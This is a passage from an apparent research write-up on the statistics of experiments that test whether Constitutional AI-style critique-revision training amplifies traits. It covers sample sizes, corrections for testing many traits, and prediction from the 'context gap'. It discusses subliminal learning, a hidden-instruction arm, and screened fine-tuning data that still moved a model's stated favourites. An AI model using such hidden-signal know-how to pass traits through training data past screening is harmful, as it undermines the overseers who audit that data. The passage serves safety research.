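| 16% against 24% (the toy model's restarted and continued training after five rounds) | 390 |

More rounds make a growing trait easier to detect, but they multiply the cost of training and give random errors more time to accumulate.

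Testing 50 traits at the 5 per cent level would flag two or three by chance even if nothing had changed, so the results need correction. Holm's method ranks the results and tests the strongest against a threshold of 0.05/50, the next against 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first failure. This limits the chance of any false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged traits. Holm suits a few traits chosen as the main test, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a long exploratory list.

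The figure of 1,770 also assumes that each answer comes from a different prompt. Repeated answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so they add less information. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that allows for this and for testing both models on the same prompts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of prompts, δ the difference to detect, and K the number of answers each model gives per prompt. The σ² terms measure how much answers to the same prompt vary, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies across prompts.

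Suppose a fifth of the variation in the phrase's use comes from differences between prompts, and each model answers every prompt ten times. If the models answer different prompts, the researchers need about 500 prompts per model. If the models answer the same prompts and their rates across prompts have a correlation of 0.9, about 180 are enough. A trained model will probably use the phrase in response to much the same prompts as its starting checkpoint, so giving both models the same prompts should greatly reduce the number needed.

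If a trait depends on a single token, such as a choice between two labelled options, the researchers can avoid sampling noise by reading the token's probability directly. Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise because it changes the rate they are trying to measure. In one example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a true average of 67 per cent becomes 75 per cent at temperature zero.

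If the experiment has several arms, one analysis can cover all the comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes a model that estimates an effect for each language model and treats the questions as a random sample. From a test on six open models and 1,497 shared questions, Mandujano Reyes concludes that claims about which model is better hold up only if the analysis pairs results by question and corrects for multiple comparisons.

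Thousands of answers from one trained model measure only that model, and another run of the same recipe might give a different result. If, for illustration, the phrase's rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, detecting a three-point difference between two arms would take about nine training runs in each, however many answers the researchers collected from every model. Nief and colleagues found in their subliminal learning experiments that the random seed for generating data mattered much more than the seed for training. Each run should therefore start with new answers, critiques and revisions, because retraining on the same dataset would understate the variation.

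Eight arms with nine runs each would take 72 runs, not counting the extra rounds. The researchers could start with 27 runs, covering the main arm, the arm with unrevised answers and the arm with the hidden instruction. They would run the rest only if a trait in the main arm grew by more than a threshold they had set in advance.

### A prediction that can fail

Before training, the researchers can measure the context gap by comparing how often a trait appears in the checkpoint's ordinary answers and in its revisions. This takes little extra work because the revisions already exist as training data. In the toy model, the sign of the gap determines whether the trait should grow or shrink.

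To predict the size of the change, the researchers also need to estimate how much of the gap between ordinary answers and revisions training closes. They can do this by measuring a stated trait in a pilot run. For example, if ordinary answers are polite 50 per cent of the time, revisions 90 per cent and the trained model's answers 82 per cent, training has closed about 70 per cent of the gap in log-odds. If it closes the same share for a phrase that appears in 10 per cent of answers and 13 per cent of revisions, the phrase should appear in 12 per cent of answers after one round.

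If the rate stays at 10 per cent, the prediction is wrong and training doesn't pass on this trait as readily as politeness. If it rises above 13 per cent, the prediction is also wrong, because the learner uses the phrase more often than the text it copied. Something besides imitation is then raising the rate, such as a hidden signal or the pull towards prior habits that iterated-learning theory predicts.

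The researchers can also correlate predicted and actual changes across the whole list of traits. With 50 independent traits, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.4. Related traits tend to move together, so the researchers would need a longer list or a stronger correlation. If the correlation is close to zero, the context gap doesn't explain which traits grow.

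If a trait can't be counted in the text, the prediction has to come from activations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on Qwen3-14B in *From Data to Behavior*. They averaged the model's activations over a training dataset, then added that average to the model's activations while it answered questions about its favourites, before any fine-tuning. They compared these answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the same data, which they had screened to remove visible references to each favourite.

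| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method was close for pandas and the UK, badly underestimated the change for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York City. These weren't true advance predictions, because the researchers tried a range of strengths for the added activations and picked the best result. An experiment on critique-revision training should fix the strength beforehand, perhaps by using stated traits to choose it.

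The context gap can also change as the model changes, which may be why the cues that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used looked safe before training. The researchers should measure the gap again after every round and publish a new prediction before the next one. For refusals, they should measure the probability of a compliant opening as well as the compliance rate.

### What a null result would exclude

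If the trained and starting models used the phrase equally often in 1,770 answers each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +2 percentage points. This result would make a rise of three points or more unlikely, but it could hardly rule out the two-point rise that the toy model predicts for the first round. Because such a small rise could compound with further training, a null result after one round would be weak evidence about the effect of many rounds.

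A null result would also apply only to the traits, prompts and model tested. A trait that appears once in 10,000 answers could double in frequency without being noticed, as could one that depends on a particular cue if the tests don't include that cue. Effects in related experiments grew with the size of the model or the dataset, so a null result from a few thousand revisions would leave the original Constitutional AI recipe largely untested.

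How much we can learn from a null result depends on the context gap. If no trait was more common in the revisions than in the ordinary answers, the theory predicts no growth, and a different constitution might still cause growth. If several traits were clearly more common in the revisions, and the arm with the hidden instruction showed that the tests could detect growth, a null result would count against the idea that the context gap drives amplification.
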